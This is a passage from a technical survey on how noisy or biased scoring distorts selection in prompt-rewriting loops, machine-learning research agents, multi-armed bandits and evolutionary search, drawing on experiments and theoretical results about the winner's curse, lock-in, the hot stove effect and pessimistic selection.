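| 4 | 64 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.25 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
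| 16 | 16 | 9 | 16.8 | 1.7 |

Selecting from four candidates with a perfect evaluator would gain 3.1 points. Selecting with the 16-item test loses about two-thirds of that gain, yet the apparent gain is three times the 3.1 points. Scoring 16 candidates on 16 items takes the same 256 evaluations as scoring four on 64 and produces almost the same real lead, but its apparent lead is three times as large. Noisy scoring of many candidates on few items each can be sensible as long as nobody treats the winning score as accurate.

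Using more items reduces only random error. If a judge's bias toward long answers adds a spread of 6 points unrelated to true value, the real lead with 256 items is 1.3 points instead of 2.5.

In the examples so far, the winner is at least better than the average candidate, but in a keep-if-better loop it has to beat the current version, and most rewrites make the instruction worse. Suppose the average rewrite is 5 points worse than the current instruction, whose score is accurate. With 16 items, the highest-scoring of four rewrites looks 4.8 points better on average but is actually 4.0 points worse, so the loop will often accept a worse instruction and record it as an improvement. With 256 items, it looks 1.1 points worse on average, and the loop will usually reject it.

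### What happened in real loops

Hu and Tang tested this arithmetic on their prompt-rewriting loops. With 16 items, the winner's real lead over the other rewrites was between 1% and 51% of its apparent lead, depending on the model and the task. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the measured gain exceeded the real gain by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items and 3.2 points with 64. The predicted figures were 9.0 and 3.8. The predictions were close on average but off by several points in some individual settings.

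Before starting the main study, they wrote down their hypotheses. They ran each configuration eight times for 20 rounds. The loops reused the same selection set in every round, as most such systems do. The table shows results for loops that accepted any measured improvement. "Excess" is the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
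|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, question types | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, question types | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, bank queries | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, school mathematics | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The larger set made the loops' scores much less inflated on every task, but it clearly raised real accuracy only on question types. On that task, the generator wrote useful rewrites and a better evaluator could find them. On bank queries it wrote few useful rewrites, so there was little to select with either set. With 16 items, the selection-set score on bank queries rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same. An inflated score therefore shows that the loop's report is wrong, but not how much accuracy was lost through faulty selection.

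It also doesn't show that the system got worse. Hu and Tang's exploratory loops on bank queries lost 5.4 points with 16 items, which suggested that false improvements were accumulating, but the loss disappeared in the larger study.

Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, had the same problem when it started from a competent instruction for question types. With 16 items, its revisions averaged a reported gain of 14.8 points but an actual loss of 1.5 points. With 256 items, the average reported gain was 6.0 points and the actual gain was 4.6. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the others, so they treat the combined figures as exploratory.

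They then examined GEPA and another prompt optimizer, MIPROv2. MIPROv2 writes a pool of instructions at the start and searches among them, so it is close to the fixed generator in the formulas. The table shows gains over the starting prompt, with GEPA stopped after 2,250 evaluation calls.

| Optimizer and task | Items | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, question types | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
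| GEPA, question types | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, question types | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, question types | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, bank queries | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, bank queries | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A larger validation set did not increase GEPA's real gains. Under a fixed budget, the smaller set allowed 91 candidate programs instead of 9, and the extra search made up for the less accurate scoring. The reported gains do not show this tradeoff.

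The MIPROv2 runs isolate the effect of selection most cleanly, because the small and large validation sets were used to choose from nearly the same pool of instructions. Scoring on the larger set raised real accuracy on question types by 5.6 points, but it took 16 times as much evaluation per candidate. The small set, with 16 items, did worse partly because of ties. In three of its ten runs, six to nine candidates shared the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt.

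### Stricter acceptance

Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change reduces false improvements. Under the same model, if the average rewrite has an effect of *μ* points, the best rule for a single decision is to accept only when the measured gain exceeds −*μ*·*e*²/*s*². With an average effect of −5 and a true spread *s* of 3, the required gain is 2.8 points with 256 items and 45 points with 16, so a 16-item test would almost never justify a change.

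On single decisions with fresh test items, a cautious rule worked better. With 16 items, accepting any measured improvement lost an average of 0.47 points per decision, while a rule based on this calculation, using data from a pilot run, gained 0.28. The cautious rule did better mainly because it accepted fewer changes, in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. The changes it accepted were no more reliable, since more than half were still harmful under both rules.

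The advantage disappeared over complete runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points below simple acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1. A rule that picked the winner on half the items and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. Neither rule helped, though the differences are not clearly distinguishable from zero. Requiring statistical significance at the 5% level was much worse on question types, where it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

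Over eight runs with the smaller model, simple acceptance kept 22 changes, four of them harmful, and gained 13.7 points. The significance test kept two, neither harmful, and gained 6.3. The test gained less because most first rewrites of the one-sentence starting instruction were real improvements, and wrongly rejecting one did more harm than accepting a few bad changes later. Leniency also does less harm to precision when *p* is high. A rule strict enough for the later rounds, when few rewrites help, would reject too many good rewrites in the first.

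### How a lucky incumbent blocks improvement

Reusing the test items also causes what Hu and Tang call lock-in, an effect that the formulas for fresh items leave out. Suppose the current instruction has a true value of 60 but scores 70 on the selection set because it happens to suit those items. A rewrite with a true value of 65 that scores 65 is a real improvement, but the loop rejects it. The loop will keep rejecting such rewrites for as long as it reuses the items, unless the rewrites also happen to suit them.

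The data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was still inflated by 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20, after allowing for any luck in the starting instruction's score. When the current instruction had itself been selected, accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, while the model for fresh items predicted 9.7. An inflated score for the current instruction would shrink the overstatement in this way, because a new instruction's luck adds to its measured gain only after offsetting the current instruction's luck.

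The number of improvements the loops missed is less certain. In a separate set of runs with 256 items, 16% of late-round rewrites did better than the current instruction on held-out items, but only 1.7% did better on the selection set. Most of the apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, which is within the held-out test's error, and only 2.3% of late-round rewrites were better by more than that.

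Lock-in also protects a loop by acting as a stricter acceptance rule. In three runs of one setting, Hu and Tang drew new test items every round. The loops accepted twice as many changes as when the items stayed the same, and 39% of the accepted changes were harmful, compared with 25%. The final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs aren't conclusive, but new items evidently don't solve the problem if there are too few to tell good rewrites from bad ones.

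A bug can cause an extreme form of lock-in. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) describes research agents whose faulty evaluation code returned a perfect validation score regardless of the data. No later solution could beat that score, so the search made no further progress.

### Research agents

Agents that do machine-learning research face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They train a model, check it on a validation set, and use the result to decide what to try next. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explains that after many rounds, an agent may have tuned its model to the validation examples instead of finding one that works on new data.

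The usual test is MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) that changed only how each agent's final submission was chosen. Choosing it by its score on the competition's hidden test, instead of its validation score, raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The agents had already written these better solutions but had not chosen them. The figure probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the experiment used the hidden test both to choose submissions and to grade them, and some of those chosen will have scored well by luck.

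AIRA2, a research agent built at Meta, divides the labelled data once, before the search begins. Agents train on 80%, a separate program scores every solution on a hidden 10%, and the system uses the last 10% only to pick the final solution. In earlier systems, agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, so a solution could win because it had an easy split of the data.

On 30 competitions, a version of AIRA2 with self-reported scores reached an average percentile rank of 56.8 among human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With hidden, consistent scoring, the averages were 71.8 and 76.0. (The paper's text gives slightly smaller improvements than its results table.) Picking the final solution on the 10% of the data that the search had not used was only slightly better than picking it on the 10% that had guided the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude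 that noisy, inconsistent scoring had caused most of the decline that earlier researchers attributed to overfitting. A perfect final pick would still have added about 4 percentile points.

The improvement of 15 to 20 points can't all be credited to better selection, because AIRA2's scores also determine which solutions the agents build on. Another version of the system comes closer to a fixed generator. Its agents write every solution with no memory of earlier ones, and the system keeps the one with the best hidden score. This version reached 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72, ahead of the version that evolved its solutions using self-reported scores, though each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. It gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours, while the full system gained 4.2.

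## Why does further trying correct some overestimates and not others?

The simplest system whose scores steer exploration has a fixed list of candidates and uses past scores only to choose which one to try next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit. Each candidate is an arm with an unknown average payoff, and in each round the system pulls one arm and sees a noisy payoff. In an AI system, an arm might be a prompt and a pull might be one run of that prompt on a randomly drawn task.

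### Losses while trying and losses at the end

Regret is the payoff a learner loses by not choosing the best arm. If the best arm has a true average of μ*, the cumulative regret after *n* rounds adds up the losses made while trying:

*R* = Σ (μ* − true average of the arm pulled in each round)

Simple regret counts only the loss from the final recommendation:

*r* = μ* − true average of the recommended arm

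*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference between cumulative and simple regret with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every patient given a worse treatment suffers, so cumulative regret matters. When a company tests formulas for a face cream, it cares only about the one it will sell, so simple regret matters. Most improvement loops resemble the face cream test, because their designers care about the version they release and not about failures along the way.

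Bubeck and colleagues divide a learner into an allocation strategy, which handles exploration by choosing the next arm to pull, and a recommendation strategy, which handles selection by choosing an arm at the end.

A standard way to keep cumulative regret low is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. In round *t* it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(α ln *t* / *T*)

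where *T* is the number of pulls the arm has had and α sets the amount of exploration. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for arms with few pulls, and it grows slowly while the learner ignores an arm, so every arm eventually gets another turn. Over *n* rounds, UCB pulls each inferior arm a number of times roughly proportional to ln *n*. Its cumulative regret therefore also grows like ln *n*, which is the best achievable rate.

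Bubeck and colleagues proved that this thrift has a price. The lower the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the more slowly its simple regret can fall. Suppose a method keeps cumulative regret below a constant times ε(*n*) on every problem with pass/fail payoffs. Then for any three or more arms with different averages, all below 1, some ordering of the arms gives an expected simple regret of at least

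(Δ/2) × e^(−*D*ε(*n*))

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and *D* is a constant that depends on the arms. For UCB, ε(*n*) is ln *n*, so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of *n*. Pulling every arm equally often has a much higher cumulative regret, but its simple regret falls exponentially.

The proof relies on the chance that the best arm produces only failures. Suppose that arm succeeds 60% of the time. While it keeps failing, a method with low cumulative regret has to treat it as a worthless arm and give it few pulls, perhaps ten in 1,000 rounds. The probability that all ten fail is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If the learner divided the 1,000 rounds equally among three arms, the best arm would have to fail 333 times in a row, which is practically impossible. The proof also supposes that the worst arm has produced only failures, so the learner can't tell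 the two apart. Any rule that happened to recommend the best arm would recommend the worst if the two swapped places.

The result concerns large *n*. With 20 arms and 1,000 rounds, equal division gives each arm only 50 pulls, and most pulls go to clearly poor arms. Bubeck and colleagues show, by theory and simulation, that methods with low cumulative regret can make better recommendations when *n* is small or moderate. If a learner recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, its expected simple regret is exactly *R*/*n*, which goes to zero under UCB as *n* grows. A higher α moves UCB toward equal division, which increases the loss during learning but improves the guarantee for the final recommendation.

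### The hot stove effect

The unlucky best arm in that proof is an extreme case of the hot stove effect (Denrell and March, 2001, *Adaptation as Information Restriction*). The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on a stove again, even a cold one. A learner that repeats what has worked will keep trying an overrated option and so discover its mistake, but it will avoid an underrated option and never collect the evidence that would correct the low estimate.

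Suppose arm A succeeds 50% of the time and arm B succeeds 60% of the time. The learner has tried each arm ten times and from now on follows the greedy rule, always picking the arm with the higher observed average.

If A succeeded in eight of ten trials by luck, its estimate is 0.8. If B's estimate is an accurate 0.6, the learner picks A. Each new trial of A adds half a success on average, so after 20 more trials A has about 18 successes in 30, an average of 0.6, and the learner is about to switch to B. Choosing A instead of B lost an average of 0.1 successes in each of those 20 rounds, or 2 in total.

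If B was unlucky and succeeded only four times, its estimate is 0.4. If A's is an accurate 0.5, the learner again picks A, but this time trying A doesn't correct the mistake. New trials confirm that A is worth about 0.5, and B's estimate stays at 0.4 because the learner isn't trying it. The learner loses 0.1 per round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. A's average might fall below 0.4 by chance and give B another turn, but this becomes less likely with each trial. An arm like B succeeds four times or fewer in 17% of samples of ten.

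UCB corrects this mistake quickly. If α is 2 and A's average stays at 0.5, B's bonus grows enough for the learner to try B again after about four more trials of A.

Keep-if-better loops like Hu and Tang's have no such bonus. They never retest a rejected instruction, so a good rewrite that scores poorly on an unlucky draw of test items is lost unless the model happens to write it again.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect appears even if a learner only tries an option less often, without abandoning it. In one example, an option has a true average of zero and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is not. The final average of all the payoffs is −0.141 in expectation, and it is negative 58.7% of the time. A first average of +1 shrinks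 to about 0.17 because ten new payoffs dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 because the learner adds just one. The bias comes entirely from this difference in how much data the learner collects, and it disappears as the number of samples grows.

Better statistics solve only part of the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start with correct beliefs about how options vary and give small samples less weight. Their estimates are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, more than half of these learners still end up with an estimate below the prior average.

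A greedy learner can sometimes correct itself if it knows how the arms relate to one another. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the exact condition, called self-identifiability. Learning the true average reward of any inferior arm must be enough to show that the arm is inferior. Suppose a learner knows that one of two arms, A and B, has an average reward of 0.5 and the other 0.6, but not which is which. If A is the worse arm, its observed average will settle near 0.5 as the learner keeps trying it, which shows that B is better. When the condition fails, some sets of early results keep the greedy learner on an inferior arm, and its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, though the chance of getting such results can be quite low.

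Deliberately retrying options that look bad also means retrying some that really are bad. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation makes a learner more willing to try risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with poor ones.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong evaluator

So far the evaluator has reported every success and failure correctly, and only luck has misled the learner. Suppose instead that the evaluator passes every success and rejects all of B's failures, but passes 40% of A's failures. A then passes 70% of the time, because 50% of its tries succeed and another 20% are failures that the evaluator passes, while B passes 60%.

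More trials now bring A's average closer to 0.7, which is the wrong number. An arm's average score has three parts:

average score = true value + evaluator's bias + luck

More trials reduce the part of an overestimate that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from biased feedback. UCB can't help in the long run, because its bonus compensates for scarce evidence and there is plenty of evidence favouring A. The table gives approximate losses for a greedy learner.

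| Source of the error | Effect of further trials | Loss over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A starts at 0.8 by luck | A's average falls to 0.6 after about 20 trials | 2 |
| B starts at 0.4 by bad luck | The learner tries only A, so B stays at 0.4 | 100 |
| The evaluator adds 0.2 to A | A's average settles at 0.7 | 100 |

The size of the bias matters because A is only 0.1 worse than B. If the evaluator added 0.05 to A, the learner would still eventually prefer B, but it would need about four times as many trials. The bias would halve the apparent gap, and the number of trials needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size.

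A new trial corrects an overestimate only if it brings new evidence, so an overestimate caused by luck can also persist, like one caused by evaluator bias. Hu and Tang's loops stayed locked in because they reused their test items. In a bandit with fresh draws, the current instruction's inflated score would have fallen within a few rounds.

### Which way do the averages err?

The hot stove effect makes averages too low, while the winner's curse makes the top scorer's average too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) explains how both can occur in the same search by separating the rules for sampling arms, stopping and choosing which arm to report.

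Sampling is optimistic if a higher payoff from an arm makes the learner pull that arm more often. Greedy, UCB and most other common methods meet this condition. For an arm that someone picks in advance, the error in its average is, in expectation,

bias = −Cov(average, number of pulls) / expected number of pulls

Under optimistic sampling with a fixed stopping time, arms with high averages tend to be pulled more often, so the bias is negative. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) had already shown this for many common methods, and its simulations linked an average that was low by chance at round 100 to fewer later samples. Shin and colleagues simulated three arms with true averages of 1, 2 and 3 over 200 rounds. All three estimates were too low under both UCB and Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best.

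Optimistic stopping, where higher payoffs end the trial sooner, pushes averages up. Suppose an engineer tests a prompt that succeeds half the time and stops at the first success. If the first run succeeds, the observed success rate is 100%. If the first success comes on the second run, it is 50%. For a true rate μ, the expected average is μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), which is 0.69 when μ is 0.5. Optimistic choosing, where a higher payoff makes an arm more likely to be the one reported, also pushes the reported average up, even if the learner sampled every arm equally.

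When a search uses its results to decide what to sample, when to stop and which arm to report, the net direction of the bias is hard to predict. The algorithm lil'UCB looks for the best arm by sampling optimistically, stopping when one arm has had a large enough share of the pulls, and reporting that arm. Shin and colleagues proved that the reported arm's average is too high in expectation, whatever the arms' payoffs. In their simulations, the overstatement was larger when the best arm was far ahead, because the algorithm stopped sooner and had less data.

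For this reason they call the title of the 2017 paper misleading for practitioners, who might conclude that a bandit's averages are safe underestimates. The log of a search can understate the arms it dropped and overstate the one it recommends, and a team that deploys the recommended arm will then get less than its logged average. These biases arise even when the evaluator makes no systematic errors. If the evaluator is lenient toward some arms, that leniency adds its own upward bias to their averages.

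### Optimism for exploring, pessimism for choosing

UCB acts as if each arm were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. This works while the learner can still gather data, because trying an overrated arm produces the evidence that lowers its estimate. No trials follow a final choice, so an overestimate that led to it is never corrected.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system must learn from a fixed set of past data, have therefore reversed the rule. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract the same measure of uncertainty that exploration methods add as a bonus. They trace the need for this to a "spurious correlation" between the choice and the errors. This is the winner's curse again, which is worst when some arms have few observations. Subtracting a suitable penalty removes this source of loss. The remaining loss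 depends on how well the data cover the best option, and no method can eliminate it.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which picking the arm with the highest average in the data fails. The best arm always pays 0.5, and every other arm pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data contain 490 pulls of the best arm and one pull of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten paid 1. If so, the learner picks an arm with an average of 1 in the data and earns 0.25 less per pull, on average, than the best arm would pay. More data about the best arm wouldn't help, because its average is already exactly right.

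The remedy is to rank arms by a lower confidence bound (LCB), the average minus a penalty that shrinks with more observations. With the penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, the best arm's bound is about 0.40 and the bound of an arm that gave a reward on its only pull is about −1.16, so the learner picks the best arm.

Pessimism is not always the right rule for fixed data. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared adding the uncertainty term, ignoring it and subtracting it. In the worst case, all three are as good as any method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor, but they differ on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the data contain many observations of at least one good arm. Optimism does well if the data contain many observations of every bad arm and few or none of the good ones, because the learner can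 then infer that an arm with little data is probably better.

The condition for optimism is harder to meet. Xiao and colleagues considered data that cover a random subset of the arms well and the rest barely at all. With *k* arms, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism with a probability of at least 1 − 1/*k*, which is 50% for two arms and 90% for ten. They also proved that any method that does as well as possible in one environment will do arbitrarily worse than necessary in another.

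A system can use both rules on the same scores. Suppose prompt X scores 0.70 with a margin of error of 0.02, and prompt Y scores 0.74 with a margin of 0.10. Y has the higher upper bound (0.84, compared with 0.72 for X), so it is the one to test further. But if the team has to release a prompt today, X is the safer choice because its lower bound is 0.68, compared with 0.64 for Y.

Neither rule protects against a lenient evaluator. A confidence bound measures how much luck could have affected an average, assuming the scores are right in expectation. In the two-arm example, both of A's bounds converge on its inflated score of 0.7. Pessimism can even favour A, because A has had most of the trials and its penalty is therefore smaller than B's.

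### When the bias has a pattern

No number of trials can reveal the extra 0.2 in A's score, because an arm worth 0.5 with a bonus of 0.2 produces the same scores as an arm worth 0.7. A learner can correct a systematic error from scores alone only if it knows something about the error's form.

Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022) study a case in which correction is possible in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*. In a linear bandit, each option has known features, and its true value is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. Here, every option belongs to one of two known groups, and the evaluator adds a fixed amount ω to the scores of options in one group and subtracts it from the scores in the other. If the best option belongs to the disadvantaged group and the top-scoring one doesn't, a standard algorithm that ignores the bias settles on the wrong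 option, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

Correcting the bias requires trying options that the learner knows to be poor. Suppose a judge adds ω to the scores of long answers and subtracts it from the scores of short ones, and an answer's true value depends on its accuracy and clarity. Of the two leading prompts, P gives long answers that are accurate but unclear, and Q gives short answers that are clear but inaccurate. P scores 0.7 and Q scores 0.5. If ω is zero, P is better. If ω is 0.15, Q is better, because P's true value is 0.55 and Q's is 0.65. More trials of P and Q can't show which value of ω is correct, because the scores would be 0.7 and 0.5 in either case.

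A learner could measure the judge's bonus for length by trying a prompt that produces long answers with no accuracy or clarity. The prompt's true value is zero, so its entire score is the bonus. But if Q is the best prompt, each trial gives up 0.65 in true value. Ordinary bandit methods stop trying such an option as soon as it looks bad, so they lose the means of measuring the bias.

Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm handles the two tasks separately. Within each group, the bias affects every option equally, so the algorithm can compare scores directly and discard the worse options. To compare the groups, it estimates ω by trying the set of options that lets it do so with the least lost reward, including poor options if necessary. If the best options of the two groups remain too close to separate, it stops estimating ω and chooses the one that seems better, because a small difference in value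 does not justify many more trials of poor options.

In the worst case, regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^(2/3), compared with *T*^(1/2) for linear bandits with unbiased feedback. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000. Gaucher and colleagues proved that for some sets of options no algorithm can do much better. The extra regret arises when both groups contain options close to the best. If one group contains all of them, the problem is about as hard as it would be without bias.

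The bias in this model stays constant, but *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) examines a bias that grows as the learner acts on it. Its example is a hiring committee that favours people similar to its members. New employees later join the committee, so each hire from a group raises the scores of future candidates from that group and slightly lowers everyone else's. The learner observes an arm's true value only after it has been multiplied by a weight that rises with the arm's share of past choices.

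Suppose each arm's weight equals its share of the choices, and two arms have true values of 0.4 and 0.6. With equal shares, they appear to be worth 0.2 and 0.3, which is the right order. If the worse arm has had 70% of the choices, it appears to be worth 0.28 and the better one 0.18. The order reverses once the worse arm's share exceeds 60%. From then on, trying the worse arm further enlarges the overestimate by making it look even better.

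Faw and colleagues proved that UCB's regret grows in proportion to time on a simple problem of this kind. They also simulated three standard algorithms on the two arms above for 20,000 rounds. All three usually favoured the worse arm when it started with a large advantage, and sometimes even when the better arm started ahead.

A learner that knows the exact form of the bias could divide each score by its weight to get an unbiased estimate, but this would also magnify the noise. For an arm with 1% of past choices, the division would multiply the random error by 100.

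A simpler method works better. The learner tries all the remaining arms in turn, equally often, and drops an arm only when it has fallen clearly behind. This keeps the shares almost equal, so the weights are almost equal too and the scores stay in the right order. Faw and colleagues proved that the regret of this method grows only logarithmically, even if the learner doesn't know the form of the bias, as long as the run is long enough and the initial advantages are not too large. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of arms. With ten arms at equal shares, every weight is about 0.1, so a real gap of 0.2 looks like 0.02 and takes about 100 times as many trials to detect. Some extra regret is unavoidable, because their lower bound applies even to a learner that knows the bias exactly.

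An AI loop would have the same structure if its developers regularly retrained the judge on outputs the loop had accepted. Giving every kind of candidate equal turns would then limit the bias, because the bias comes from unequal shares. But equal turns would not correct a judge that always adds 0.2 to A's score. The learner would try A and B equally often, find that A scored higher, and drop B.

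## What happens in evolutionary search when a bad solution scores too well?

Evolutionary search makes new candidates by altering old ones, so a candidate that scores too well can pass its faults on to its descendants. In a bandit problem, where the learner chooses from a fixed list, an overrated arm wastes only the rounds in which the learner picks it.

An evolutionary algorithm repeats four steps. It chooses parents from its current candidates, makes altered copies of them (the offspring) by mutation, scores the offspring with an evaluator, and chooses which candidates survive to the next round. Mutation might mean flipping bits in a string, adjusting the settings of a robot's controller or asking a language model to edit a program. Many algorithms are elitist, meaning they replace their best-scoring candidate only with one that scores at least as well. Some also keep an archive of candidates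 that differ from one another and draw parents from it.

Usually only survivors can become parents, so a selection error in one round becomes an exploration error in the next. Elitism can make the error last, because an over-scored candidate stays in the population until another candidate matches its inflated score.

### One parent and one mutant

The simplest version, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, has a single parent and makes one mutant each round, which replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2025) worked out how well this algorithm performs when scores contain random errors.

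The test problem is LeadingOnes, in which a string's value is the number of 1s before its first 0, so 11101101 is worth 3. In the simplest version of the analysis, each mutation flips one random bit, and with probability *q* the evaluator scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped.

Suppose the evaluator flips the fourth bit of 11101101, so it scores 11111101 instead and records 6 for a string worth 3. The algorithm will then reject any mutant that scores below 6. But a mutation that flips the fourth bit produces 11111101, which really is worth 6 and can replace the parent. No other single-bit mutation improves the string, so the inflated score doesn't block any single-bit improvement.

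The inflated score and its repair both depend on the same bit. In a string of *n* bits, an error that inflates the score has a probability of at most *q*/*n* per round. Once the score is inflated, the algorithm has a probability of at least (1 − *q*)/*n* per round of finding a string that deserves it. Scores that are too low do limited harm, because the recorded score never falls. Antipov and Doerr proved that the expected number of rounds to reach the best string is at most about

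(1 + *q*)*n*² / (1 − *q*)²

This is *n*² without errors, 1.9*n*² if 20% of evaluations are faulty and 6*n*² if half are.

The algorithm gets this protection only if it scores each parent just once. Most theoretical studies instead assume that it re-scores the parent every time it compares it with a mutant, so that one lucky score can't have a lasting effect. On LeadingOnes, re-scoring does far more harm than keeping a lucky score.

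Suppose the parent has 100 bits and the first 90 are 1s. When the algorithm re-scores it, the evaluator flips the tenth bit by mistake, so the parent scores 9. A mutant whose first 0 is in position 50 is worth only 49, but it replaces the parent. The bits after position 50 no longer affect the value, so later mutations can damage them without lowering the score. Mistakes like this are easy to make near the optimum, where most mutations make the string worse. With re-scoring, the algorithm stays efficient only if the error rate is at most of the order of (log *n*)/*n*². For 100 bits, ignoring constants, that is about one evaluation in 2,000.

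Antipov and Doerr also ran both versions 128 times at each of several string lengths, with errors that could flip any number of bits. At the highest error rate, the evaluator altered its copy of the string in about 63% of evaluations. Without re-scoring, the algorithm found the best string within the time limit in all but one run. With re-scoring, on strings of 512 bits, the best string it found was worth less than 10% of the maximum on average.

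Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, found a similar contrast on OneMax, an easier problem in which a string's value is its number of 1s. Without re-scoring, the algorithm remains efficient even when nearly every evaluation is faulty. With re-scoring, it tolerates error rates only on the order of (log *n*)/*n*, or about 5% for 100 bits, again ignoring constants. Requiring the mutant to beat the re-scored parent by two points restores nearly all of the lost tolerance. They also proved that errors can speed up the search on a "trap" problem, where accurate scores lead away from the best string.

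### When a population works better than averaging

A more careful form of re-scoring evaluates each candidate many times and uses the average. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) proved that taking more scores can help up to a point and then stop helping. They studied LeadingOnes with an evaluator that flips one random bit in every evaluation. With one score per candidate, the expected running time grows exponentially with *n*. With about *n*⁴ log *n* scores per candidate, it grows only polynomially, but with *n*⁵ or more it becomes exponential again.

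This happens because the evaluator is biased against the perfect string. In a ten-bit example, the evaluator always flips one bit of 1111111111, so that string's scores average 4.5. The string 1111111110 averages 4.6, because the evaluator sometimes flips the final 0 and scores the string as perfect. With a moderate number of repeats, noise hides this small difference while larger, correct differences become clear. With too many repeats, the algorithm reliably ranks the wrong string first because, as with bandits, more trials average out random error but not bias.

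Qian and colleagues also constructed a problem on which averaging fails for any fixed number of repeats but a population of parents succeeds. As a simple illustration, suppose candidates are worth between 0 and 100, and the evaluator has a 50% chance of reversing each score to 200 minus the true value. Every candidate then averages 100, so averaging can't distinguish them. But suppose the algorithm holds ten candidates, scores each one once and drops the lowest scorer. Unreversed scores are below 100 and reversed ones are above it, so the algorithm drops the worst of the candidates with unreversed scores. It drops the best candidate only if the evaluator reverses the scores of all nine others, which has a probability of about 0.2% that halves with each additional candidate.

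Earlier research on OneMax found that even a small parent population is enough, growing only with the logarithm of the string's length, when every evaluation flips a bit. But Qian and colleagues built another problem on which neither a population nor averaging a fixed number of scores works. Adaptive sampling, which repeats evaluations only until a difference is clear, succeeds on it.

All these results concern toy problems with random errors, and the case against re-scoring depends on two of their features. A string that deserves the inflated score is only a mutation or two away, and each offspring gets its own error instead of inheriting its parent's. Elitism is riskier when candidates that deserve the inflated score are rare. Few late rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops were improvements, and instructions with lucky scores probably blocked some of those. Antipov and Doerr also cite an algorithm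 modelled on ant colonies that essentially can't solve a shortest-path problem with random edge weights unless it re-scores its solutions.

### Lucky solutions in archives

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of good solutions that behave differently, such as several ways for a robot to walk. The most widely used, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into the cells of a grid and keeps the best-scoring solution in each cell. It draws parents at random from the filled cells. A new solution enters the grid if its cell is empty or it outscores the solution already there.

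Errors can affect a solution's score or its measured behaviour. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on four legs but, because of a faulty sensor reading, seems to use three. It is faster than any real three-legged walker, so it takes the cell for three-legged walkers and keeps them out. Scores can also become more inflated over time, because a solution with a lucky score can be replaced only by a luckier one. MAP-Elites makes this worse by producing many near-copies of its current solutions, each of which gets another chance at a lucky score.

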